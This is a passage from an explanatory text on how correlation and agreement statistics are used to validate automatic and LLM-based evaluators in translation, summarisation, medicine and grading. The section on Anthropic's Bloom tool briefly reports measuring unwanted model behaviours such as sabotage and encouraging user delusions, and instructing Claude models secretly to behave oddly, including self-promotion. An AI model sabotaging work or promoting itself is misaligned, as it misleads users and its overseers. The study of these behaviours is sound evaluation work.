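| Evaluator | English–German, 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
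|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

With all 22 English–German systems, BLEU looks almost as good as ESIM, and YiSi-2 looks usable. Without the two outliers, BLEU is clearly worse than ESIM, and YiSi-2 shows no relation to human scores. The BLEU row uses sacreBLEU, a standardised implementation. Removing the outliers lowered the correlation of another BLEU implementation in the same contest from 0.92 to 0.42.

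A fall in r after removing outliers does not by itself show that the higher value was false, because removing them also narrows the range of quality. The formula for a narrow range, given earlier, can separate the two effects. For BLEU, r falls from 0.97 to 0.81 if removing the outliers cuts the standard deviation of the human scores to about a third. The falls for TER, chrF, ESIM and YiSi-1 also imply a cut to about a third. These five evaluators therefore seem to make errors of the same size with and without the outliers, and their correlations fell because the remaining systems are harder to tell apart. With the same cut, YiSi-2 should have fallen to between 0.6 and 0.7. It fell to −0.01, so its original 0.92 did come almost entirely from the outliers. (Twenty systems still leave a 95% interval of −0.45 to 0.43 around −0.01, so a moderate relation is possible.)

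The Gujarati–English figures changed in the opposite direction. Most evaluators scored the outlying system too high, and removing it raised five of the six correlations by at least 0.06 in absolute terms and the sixth, for chrF, by 0.01. YiSi-2 also scored one English–Russian system too high, and removing that system raised YiSi-2's r from −0.77 to 0.13.

### The outlier rule and its limits

Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing r, and they define them from the human scores alone. An evaluator's worst mistakes also look like outliers on a plot of both scores, and a rule that used both would delete the evidence against the evaluator. With s for the systems' human scores, the rule is:

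MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

They discard any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The factor 1.483 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) equal to the standard deviation on normal data.

Suppose seven systems have human scores of −1.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The median is 0.1, and the distances from it are 1.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which have a median of 0.1. Multiplying this by the usual factor of 1.483 gives a MAD of 0.148, so the first system has a z of −8.8. With the mean and standard deviation, its z would be only −2.2, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. An ordinary standard score cannot exceed 2.27 in absolute value with seven systems, so a cutoff of 2.5 would never remove any of them.

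The rule has drawbacks. Removing the Gujarati–English outlier hides a serious mistake by most of the evaluators, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. In the French–German contest, the rule removed three of ten systems, and r on the remaining seven is very uncertain.

The rule also fails when single answers get coarse grades. If 24 of 40 answers get a 1, the median is 1 and more than half the distances from it are zero. The MAD is then zero, so every answer with another grade counts as infinitely far from the median. A scatter plot is safer for such a set, and Mathur and colleagues consider it the best way to understand an evaluator's reliability in any case.

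### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers mostly use translation evaluators to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, people still found one system better in about half of the pairs. When it was significant but below three points, people found no significant difference in more than half. Most published papers claimed gains of one or two BLEU points. ChrF, ESIM and YiSi-1 made fewer errors than BLEU, but more than half of each evaluator's errors were common to all five evaluators in the comparison.

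Pairwise accuracy reduces such comparisons to one number. If an evaluator and people prefer the same system in 80 of 100 pairs, it is 0.8. Thompson and colleagues show that, without ties,

tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

so the measure that WMT adopted in 2021 ranks evaluators exactly as Kendall's tau does. Outliers have limited influence on it. The two English–German outliers are in 41 of the 231 possible pairs, or 18%, and they would be in 41 pairs however bad they were.

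Pairwise accuracy gives full weight to pairs that people can hardly tell apart, which was the original complaint about rho. It is also coarse, because 14 systems make 91 pairs and allow only 92 possible values. In the 2022 English–German contest, 21 evaluators had only 11 different accuracy values, ranging from 0.626 to 0.813, and five evaluators tied on one of them.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Soft pairwise accuracy gives partial credit according to how certain each preference is. For each pair of systems, Thompson and colleagues compute a p-value from the human scores and another from the evaluator's scores. They randomly swap the two systems' scores on each sentence, recompute the difference between the averages, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real one. A value near 0 means that the first system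 is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that there is nothing to choose between them. The measure is the average over all pairs of

1 − |human p − evaluator p|

Here are invented p-values for three systems and two evaluators:

| Pair | People | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

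Both evaluators rank B and C in the opposite order from the human ratings, so their pairwise accuracy is 0.67. The first evaluator's scores are as inconclusive about B and C as the human ratings are, and its soft pairwise accuracy is 0.96. The second evaluator's scores decisively favour C, and its soft pairwise accuracy is 0.81.

Thompson and colleagues compared the two measures on six contests from 2022 and 2023, with 12 to 15 systems and 20 to 25 evaluators each. Soft pairwise accuracy gave every evaluator a different value, except for two whose scores were identical, apparently because of a data error. On average, it produced 31% more significant differences between evaluators than the other measure, and it separated them into 40% more groups of distinguishable quality. On the 2022 English–German data, the number of significant differences rose from 108 to 163 of a possible 210. Soft pairwise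 accuracy also changed less when some systems were left out, and its confidence intervals were narrower.

These gains show that the measure is more sensitive and more stable, but not that it ranks evaluators more correctly. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking. The measure could also penalise a precise evaluator for reliably detecting a small real difference that noisy human ratings miss.

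Soft pairwise accuracy also needs careful interpretation on small sets. An evaluator that is undecided about every pair gets at least 0.5 on each. If all the systems were equally good, the human p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so would those of an evaluator unrelated to people. The average distance between two such values is a third, so the unrelated evaluator would score about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for pairwise accuracy. With very many sentences, nearly all p-values approach 0 or 1 and the two measures become the same, so soft pairwise accuracies from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

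### Redrawing articles, systems or both

Summarisation has fewer systems with human ratings than WMT has accumulated, and the uncertainty is easier to see. Deutsch and colleagues (2021), discussed earlier, used three benchmarks: TAC'08, with 58 systems and 48 inputs; SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 news articles; and REALSumm, with 25 systems and 100 articles.

The ratings form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each article, so there are three ways to bootstrap a correlation:

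- Redrawing the articles keeps the same systems. The interval shows how much the correlation could change if people had rated other articles.
- Redrawing the systems keeps the same articles, and the interval applies to other systems on those articles.
- Redrawing both gives an interval for new systems on new articles, which is how researchers normally use an evaluator.

The earlier figures of 68% and 94% came from REALSumm. They measure how often a 95% interval from one half of a benchmark contained the correlation in the other half. The table below gives the results on all three benchmarks for the system-level Pearson correlation of QAEval, an evaluator that generates questions from a human summary and checks how many can be answered from the machine's summary.

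| Method | TAC'08 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Redraw articles | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend redrawing both the systems and the articles. As explained earlier, a correct interval should reach about 83% in this test, not 95%. Redrawing both gave intervals that were about right on TAC'08 but too wide on SummEval and REALSumm. Fisher's formula was about right on SummEval and REALSumm but too narrow on TAC'08. Redrawing only the articles gave intervals that were too narrow on all three, because it ignores the large uncertainty that comes from the choice of systems.

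Resampling both systems and documents gave a very wide interval for ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one. The 95% interval for its system-level Kendall's tau on SummEval was −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs differently from people. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, but the data cannot rule them out. On TAC'08, which has more than three times as many systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

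### Swapping scores to compare two evaluators

The permutation test for comparing two evaluators also has three versions, which randomly swap the evaluators' scores for whole systems, whole articles or single summaries. Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping single summaries, which detected their deliberately weakened evaluator more often than a bootstrap test did. They expect conclusions from this version to hold for new systems and new articles.

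At the system level, a significant result from a permutation test is good evidence that two evaluators differ on the systems at hand, but weaker evidence that the same one would win on others. The test randomly swaps the two evaluators' scores for each summary. Over 100 articles, each evaluator's average for a system then contains about half its own scores and half the other's, so the two sets of averages become nearly identical, as do their correlations with human ratings. Even a modest real difference between the evaluators looks extreme by comparison, although it might come from the particular 16 systems in the benchmark. The simulation measured how often the tests found a real difference, but not how often they raised a false alarm when the evaluators were equally good.

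With this test, QAEval and BERTScore (which compares summaries using a neural language model) did best at the system level on TAC'08 and SummEval. None of the other evaluators consistently beat ROUGE, although researchers had proposed replacements for more than a decade.

### Scoring more summaries by machine

In SummEval and REALSumm, people rated each system's summaries of 100 articles from a test set of 11,490. An automatic evaluator can easily score the summaries of all 11,490, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, averaged each system's automatic scores over the whole test set instead of only the rated articles. They then correlated these averages with the systems' average human ratings on the 100 articles.

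The variance of the evaluators' averages fell by about 99%, as expected with 115 times as many articles. Redrawing the articles and ranking the systems again hardly changed the evaluators' rankings, whereas with 100 articles two such rankings typically had a tau of only 0.6 to 0.8. The tau between human rankings stayed at 0.85 or below.

How much this narrows the confidence interval depends on what the interval is for:

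| What the bootstrap redraws | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 51% narrower | 16% narrower |
| Systems only | 1% narrower | 6% narrower |
| Both | 14% narrower | 12% narrower |

The 51% gain applies only to conclusions about those 16 systems. For new systems the gain is 14% or less, because machine scoring adds articles but not systems. Extra machine scores are still worthwhile, since they cost little and match how researchers use the evaluator. But at the system level, rating outputs from more systems would do more to narrow a confidence interval meant to cover new systems.

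In the same paper, Deutsch and colleagues tested whether evaluators can separate systems that score about the same. They surveyed 23 summarisation papers from 2020 and 2021 and found an average reported improvement of 0.49 points of ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. On pairs of systems at most 0.5 points apart, tau for ROUGE-1 was 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 on all pairs. For BERTScore on SummEval, tau fell from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest 20%.

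The closest fifth of SummEval's 120 system pairs is also a small sample. It has 24 pairs, so a tau of 0.08 means that 13 were ranked correctly and 11 incorrectly, and one more correct pair would double it. Human ratings are also least reliable for systems of similar quality, which lowers tau for any evaluator. These data mainly show that no one had evidence that ROUGE worked for such small differences, though it may be nearly useless for them.

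### Which measures separate evaluators best

A correlation measure should distinguish good evaluators from poor ones and rank them in the same order on new data. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested 12 measures on both counts. They used 30 data sets from six benchmarks covering translation, summaries, stories, dialogue and text written from data. Unlike the older studies, theirs includes LLM graders. Of its 32 evaluators, 18 use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with different rating scales and numbers of runs.

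The 12 measures combine Pearson, Spearman and Kendall with four ways of grouping the outputs. The first is a single correlation over all outputs pooled together. The second is a correlation across systems for each input, averaged over the inputs. The third is a correlation across inputs for each system, averaged over the systems. The fourth is a correlation between the systems' average evaluator scores and their average human ratings.

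To measure consistency, Gao and colleagues split the inputs into random halves, ranked the evaluators on each half, and averaged the tau between the two rankings over 1,000 splits. To measure separation, they ran a permutation test on every pair of evaluators and averaged the p-values, so a lower average means better separation. The table gives the consistency first and the average p-value second.

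| Grouping | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.774 / 0.107 | 0.770 / 0.118 | 0.753 / 0.125 |
| Within each input | 0.768 / 0.128 | 0.738 / 0.150 | 0.739 / 0.149 |
| Within each system | 0.653 / 0.168 | 0.643 / 0.180 | 0.618 / 0.192 |
| System averages | 0.698 / 0.136 | 0.485 / 0.339 | 0.486 / 0.381 |

Pooled Pearson ranks first on both tests, but only slightly ahead of pooled Spearman. The choice of coefficient matters much more for system averages, where Pearson's r does far better than Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. The benchmarks have only 5 to 16 systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so tau can take only 11 values, and many evaluators tie or differ by a single pair.

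The result is weaker evidence for Pearson than it seems. Gao and colleagues split the inputs but kept the same systems in both halves. A system that is far worse than the rest is an outlier in both halves, so it can make r high and consistent even for evaluators that only identify that system, as YiSi-2 did in the English–German contest. The separation test swaps the scores of single outputs and also keeps the systems fixed, so neither test can detect the sensitivity to outlier systems that led WMT to abandon system-level r.

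Pooling has a similar weakness, because an evaluator can get a high pooled correlation by recognising which inputs are easy, and this works equally well on both halves of the data. Gao and colleagues cite work by Perrella and colleagues that found pooled and system-level measures can both be unfair. That work used "sentinel" evaluators, which deliberately lack information a real evaluator needs, including one that scores a translation after seeing only the source sentence.

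Gao and colleagues also tested how the correlation measures respond to finer scores. They averaged between one and ten runs of an LLM grader. Averaging more runs allows more possible scores and so produces fewer ties. Most of the correlations with human ratings rose with the number of runs, but Kendall's tau and the system-level measures hardly changed. Gao and colleagues consider this a weakness of those measures, because they expected finer scores to agree better with people. But averaging also reduces random noise in the grader, so part of the rise would occur even without ties. System averages already cancel most of that noise, which may be why more runs did not help there.

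### Pearson's return in 2026

According to its instructions, WMT (2026) ranks evaluators by their correlation with human scores, for both segments and systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from Tencent, lists the official measures. The organisers kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems and used Pairwise Difference Pearson, from DiIanni and Deutsch's *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, for segments.

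This measure takes two translations of the same segment, finds the difference between their human scores and the difference between their evaluator scores, and computes Pearson's r on these differences across all segments. Suppose people score two translations of an easy sentence 90 and 92, and two translations of a hard sentence 40 and 42, while an evaluator scores them 91 and 89, and 45 and 43. Pooled r over the four translations is 0.997, although for each sentence the evaluator prefers the translation that people scored lower. The human differences are 2 and 2, and the evaluator's are −2 and −2, so the correlation of the differences is −1 if we count each pair in both directions.

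The measure subtracts scores within a segment, so evaluators get no credit for recognising easy sentences. It also uses the size of the differences, so near-equal translations have little weight. DiIanni and Deutsch report that it ranks sentinel evaluators properly on the 2024 data. It is still a Pearson correlation, so one very bad translation can have a large effect on the result.

*Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 results, averaged over eight translation directions, and adds Tencent's own evaluator, TransRubric. Some of them are:

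| Evaluator | Segments: Pairwise Difference Pearson | Systems: soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22, a trained neural network | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |

COMET-22 scores slightly higher than chrF at the segment level but lower at the system level. The system-level figures are all high and close together, partly because even an undecided evaluator gets at least 0.5. The best LLM graders lead on both measures, but *Hy-MT3* goes too far in concluding that all LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional ones, because gemba-poly is behind chrF on both measures in the paper's own table.

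### Forty answers from five systems

These measures can be applied to the small set from earlier, with 40 answers to eight prompts, if the same five systems answered every prompt. However, system averages give only five points. An r of 0.9 would have a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99, and an evaluator that ordered the systems at random would get at least eight of the ten pairs right 12% of the time. Soft pairwise accuracy does not help much, because with eight answers per system most p-values from the human ratings will be far from 0 and 1. This evidence is too weak for choosing between systems, whichever coefficient is used.

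Pooling gives 40 points, and without outliers, Pearson and Spearman will probably be similar. Both are higher if the grader recognises easy prompts, which is useful when it must flag bad answers in live traffic but irrelevant when it picks the best of several answers to the same prompt.

Comparisons within prompts are better suited to picking answers. Each prompt has ten pairs of answers, for 80 in all, but the pairs are far from independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole prompts. The share of pairs in the right order is easy to explain and hard for one terrible answer to distort, but it counts trivial differences as much as large ones. Pearson's r on the differences gives larger differences more weight, but it is harder to explain and easier for one terrible answer to distort. If the two measures disagree about which of two graders is better, the pairs with the largest differences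 in human ratings will usually show why.

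## What published validations of LLM graders report

Translation and summarisation have large shared benchmarks, but most developers check an LLM grader on a small set of their own outputs. The correlations they publish range from below zero to above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from differences in the items, the human ratings and how researchers pooled the scores.

### What papers leave out

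Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 systems and recorded the kind of score and the statistics for each. Eleven systems give graded scores, seven choose between two outputs, three use yes/no questions, two are panels of several graders, and one is a benchmark with several kinds of label. The choice of statistic follows the kind of score, but papers seldom explain how ties, invalid answers and abstentions (answers such as "cannot assess") were handled. Some leave these out, and others count them as ordinary labels. The paper on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, is an exception because it reports agreement between the grader and people both with and without ties.

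The survey gives weaker support to their other complaint, that papers report several equivalent coefficients on yes/no labels. None of the 24 entries is a clear example. The papers that report two or three correlations use scores with more than two levels, so the coefficients can differ.

Leaving out abstentions can change a result considerably. A grader that labels 90% of 60 easy answers correctly and guesses yes or no on 40 hard ones will be right about 74 times in 100. If it abstains on the hard ones and the researchers drop them, its accuracy rises to 90%, although its judgment is no better. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want papers to report coverage, the share of answers that the grader labelled. In their three-label example discussed earlier, the highest of the three kappas is calculated from only 70 of the 100 judgments.

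Their checklist has eleven items, which mostly ask authors to:

- name the kind of score before naming any statistic
- report only one of the equivalent coefficients for yes/no labels, together with accuracy and Cohen's kappa
- print the table of agreements and disagreements, or at least precision and recall
- say how they handled ties, invalid answers and abstentions, and how many there were
- mark a criterion as "not applicable" when all its scores are the same, instead of dropping it or setting its correlation to zero
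- name the level at which they computed the statistic, such as single decisions, criteria or whole answers

The checklist does not include the number of annotated items or a confidence interval, although the paper recommends the bootstrap elsewhere. A validation on 20 items could therefore satisfy all eleven points. The checklist also relies on the human labels being sound, which Rao and Callison-Burch consider doubtful for subjective tasks.

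### Thirteen correlations from medicine

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies and summarises the correlation between LLM graders and experts in 13 of them. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values mostly come from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts rated on several dimensions at once. Scoring clinical skills is among the tasks with high correlations.

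Ten of the 13 values are Pearson's r and three are Spearman's rho, so the median mixes two statistics. This would hardly matter on normal data, where an r of 0.69 corresponds to a rho of 0.67, but it can matter a great deal when scores are skewed or heavily tied. The 172 steps of AI work discussed earlier had an r of 0.736 and a rho of 0.330, so the same data would be above the review's median by r and below its lowest value by rho. The review also interprets all 13 values as showing how well graders preserve the experts' order, but only rho measures that.

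The median mixes Pearson and Spearman coefficients, but other differences between the studies probably matter more. The studies differ in how much their items vary in quality and in how reliable their experts are, and both affect a correlation. They also differ in which result they highlight. The 0.94, for example, is for one of five dimensions in a study of psychological safety. The median of these 13 published numbers is therefore a poor forecast of a new grader's correlation.

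Two studies in the review show how much measured agreement depends on the comparison. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, because several answers then count as correct. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had deliberately altered.

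### Twenty data sets with one method

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled 20 data sets with human ratings into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH and ran the same 11 language models on them. They measured agreement with the human ratings using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for grades. GPT-4o did best, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average rho of 0.50. These averages are on different scales, so they do not show that GPT-4o was worse at categories.

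The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o, with the agreement between a single human rater and the combined ratings of all raters:

| Data set | Statistic | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, factual consistency | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat, dialogue | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990, chat safety | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
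| Recipe generation | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom, news summaries | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Across the graded data sets, GPT-4o's rho ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The average rho of the six models in the main comparison ranged only from 0.30 to 0.50, so the task mattered more than the choice among these models. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a developer cannot infer how well a grader will do on one task from how well it does on another. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a grader against human ratings for each task.

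They call the single-rater figures upper bounds, but a good grader can exceed them, as GPT-4o did on recipes. The single-rater figures are probably also somewhat too high, because each rater's own score is part of the combined rating.

When a model refused or gave an invalid answer, Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the answer with a random label. This keeps the number of items equal across models but lowers the correlation roughly in proportion to the share of replaced answers. With 2% replaced, a rho of 0.50 would become 0.49. The effect on their averages is small because their main comparison includes only models with at least 98% valid answers. It was larger on the safety data, where models often refused. But random labels push kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 on that data. Its valid labels tended to contradict the human ones.

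The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more with people's ratings of human-written text than of machine-written text. The second finding is a concern because graders mostly score machine output. However, the groups consist of different data sets, so differences in the tasks or in the spread of quality could explain these results.

### Forty transcripts

Bloom is Anthropic's tool for measuring how often a language model shows a particular unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. One model generates test conversations, and an LLM grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. To validate the grader, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by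 Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Bonett and Wright's formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. So 40 transcripts are enough to show that both graders are far better than chance, but barely enough to rank them. If both values are treated as Pearson correlations, the gap is significant on the Williams test only if the graders correlate with each other at about 0.79 or more. Gupta and colleagues say that these two agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so a correlation that high is plausible.

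The 0.86 is also the highest of 11 noisy values, so it is likely to be too high. If all 11 graders had a true rho of 0.80 and independent errors, the highest observed rho would be about 0.88 on average. The real inflation is smaller because the graders scored the same transcripts, so their errors are partly shared.

Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly refined the grading prompt after reading transcripts, and they say they based the refinements on the failures of these two Claude models. This probably helps explain why the two ranked highest. It makes the comparison with the other nine models unfair, but it does not necessarily inflate the 0.86, because the team labelled the 40 transcripts only after finishing the prompt.

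The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with about three transcripts for each. A grader could therefore get a high rho partly by recognising which behaviours tend to score high. Three transcripts are too few to measure how well the grader orders transcripts of a single behaviour, because Fisher's standard error is infinite with three items.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so Gupta and colleagues care less about rho than about agreement at the ends of the scale. They grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most often in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, they found no systematic error. Those disagreements came from things like technical jargon and borderline behaviour.

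This check is closer than the correlation to how people use the tool. But a grader that gave a 7 to every transcript that people scored 6, and otherwise matched them, would have a rho close to 1 and still overstate how often the behaviour occurs. Agreement at the ends of the scale would not reveal this error either. Only transcripts near the cut-off can reveal it, and a set of 40 spread over ten possible scores has few of them.

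In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom without relying on hand labels. They gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, then used Bloom to compare each with the same model without instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

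### Five quizzes and fourteen reports

Byun, Rajwal and Choi (*LLM-as-a-Grader*, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a university course on computational linguistics. Two doctoral students divided the marking of five short-answer quizzes and 14 team reports, and GPT-4o marked the same work. The highest reported correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks on the quizzes was a Pearson's r of 0.98.

| Quiz | Students | Human average | GPT-4o average | Pearson's r |
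|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49 | 2.18 | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 52 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 52 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 52 | 2.70 | 2.69 | 0.92 |
| All | 258 | 2.31 | 2.26 | 0.98 |

The pooled correlation is higher than the correlation for any single quiz. The quizzes had between 10 and 16 questions worth 0.2 points each, so their maximum scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 points. Both GPT-4o and the human markers gave higher totals on the longer quizzes, which raises the pooled correlation. The single-quiz correlations are a better measure of whether GPT-4o can tell a good student's answers from a poor one's. Fisher's 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.76 for the first quiz and 0.94 to 0.98 for the third, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

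GPT-4o often scored lower than the human markers, a difference that Pearson's r does not measure. It gave the same score in 55% of cases, a lower one in 39% and a higher one in 6%. Its scores were only about 0.05 points lower on average, which would seldom matter for a quiz.

The paper gives no correlation for the 14 reports. It compares the average score for each of eight sections, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one marker tended to score higher. After correction for multiple tests, GPT-4o was significantly stricter on two sections, the technical approach (1.89 against 1.99) and the results (1.75 against 1.96).

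Leaving out the correlation was reasonable, since with 14 reports even an r of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.93. In three sections, both markers gave every team the same score, so a correlation would have been undefined. But equal averages are weak evidence of agreement. Both markers averaged 0.943 on the related work section, and they would have done so even if GPT-4o had taken points from entirely different teams. The paper's conclusion that the two were closely aligned on the reports is therefore stronger than its tests support. A table of the 14 pairs of scores for each section would show how closely the markers agreed on individual reports.

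### Criteria with almost no variation

Near-constant scores are also a problem in large sets. For POLLUX, a benchmark for language models in Russian, experts spent about 24,400 hours scoring model answers on up to 66 criteria, mostly with grades of 0, 1 or 2. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) compared several LLM graders with the experts and reported Spearman's rho for each tested model and each type of task, and the mean absolute error for each criterion.

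Scores on some criteria vary too little for rho to be useful. On "absence of excessive repetitions", the experts' average was 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so nearly every answer got a 2. If one score in a hundred is below 2, about two in three random sets of 40 answers will contain only 2s, which leaves rho undefined. In the other sets, rho depends almost entirely on one or two answers. The mean absolute error is always defined, but a grader that gave every answer a 2 would have an error of only about 0.01 on this criterion.

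Pooling the criteria avoids undefined values but raises the same issue as pooling the quizzes, because a grader could get a positive rho by giving each criterion its usual score without reading the answers. The experts' average score was 1.99 for the absence of repetitions, 0.57 for literacy and 0.09 for initiative. On the part of the benchmark with unfamiliar tasks and criteria, GPT-4o had an average rho of 0.674 with the experts, and the best POLLUX grader had 0.627. Some of each figure may come from these differences between criteria, and subtracting each criterion's average score before pooling would show how much.

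### The grader's own consistency

Gupta and colleagues also had several graders score 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably, which would lower its correlation with human ratings.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose comparing a grader with human raters only after it passes a consistency test. They run the grader with the original prompt and with three slight variations, which have typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They then fit a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the quality of each item separately from how each prompt turns quality into a score. A grader passes if its measurements vary by less than 10% between prompts and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality is real variation rather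 than estimation error.

The comparison uses estimated qualities instead of raw scores because some graders use only part of the rating scale. The method also shows whether the grader separates good and bad items as widely as people do, which rho does not measure.

The consistency test can explain a low correlation, but passing it is not evidence that the grader measures the right thing. For example, a grader that scored answers by length would give nearly the same scores if the prompt contained a typo.

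### Pairs of expert raters

Human raters vary too, and *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much. The data include 1,135 five-minute sessions in which trainee teachers practised explaining a maths problem. Experts scored each session as low, middle or high on five aspects of teaching. Two or three people rated some of the sessions, so Xu and colleagues computed Spearman's rho for 27 pairs of raters, each with 20 to 80 sessions in common.

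Across all pairs and aspects, rho ranged from −0.12 on 32 sessions to 1.00 on 20 sessions. The value of 1.00 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most ratings were low. If two raters give 19 sessions the same low score and both rate the remaining session higher, their rho is 1, but it depends on that one session.

Raters 1 and 2 had 80 sessions in common, more than any other pair. Their rho was 0.87 for how well the teacher stated the lesson's objective and 0.88 for how the session ended, but only 0.33 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.52) for self-instruction, where the teacher thinks aloud about how to make sense of the problem. Self-instruction is harder to judge, and Xu and colleagues say that raters need several kinds of evidence to recognise it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the lower rho, because the same two people were rating the same sessions.

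Correlations for other pairs of raters ranged from −0.12 to 0.86 on self-instruction. On Fisher's scale, these values are spread about twice as widely as Bonett and Wright's formula would predict if every pair had the same true rho. So some pairs probably agree better than others, although the formula is less reliable for three-point ratings that are mostly low. A developer who measured agreement with only one pair of raters might conclude that the rubric was excellent or useless, depending on the pair.

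Four of the pairwise correlations were undefined because a rater had given every shared session the same score. The published averages, 0.34 for self-instruction and 0.62 for emotional self-regulation, match a calculation that counts these pairs as zero, which the checklist of Rao and Callison-Burch warns against. Leaving them out gives 0.35 and 0.66.

Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the ratings. For self-instruction, the best model had a rho of 0.56 with the human scores, compared with 0.34 between human raters. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.34, even a perfect evaluator should reach only about √0.34 = 0.58 against one rater, and somewhat more against an average of two or three. The model's higher correlation therefore does not mean that it judges teaching better than the experts do. It is close to that limit, so these ratings can't be used to measure how much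 better it could be.

### When a grader seems to agree better than people

Elangovan and colleagues explain why such comparisons can make a grader look better than it is. One of their data sets, MNLI, has 10,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each pair and took its most frequent answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for people's agreement with each other and for the grader's agreement with the human majority.

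| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Grader with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the grader seems to match the majority slightly better than people match each other, but this advantage comes entirely from the items on which people disagree. On the items where all five people gave the same answer, the grader does clearly worse than they do.

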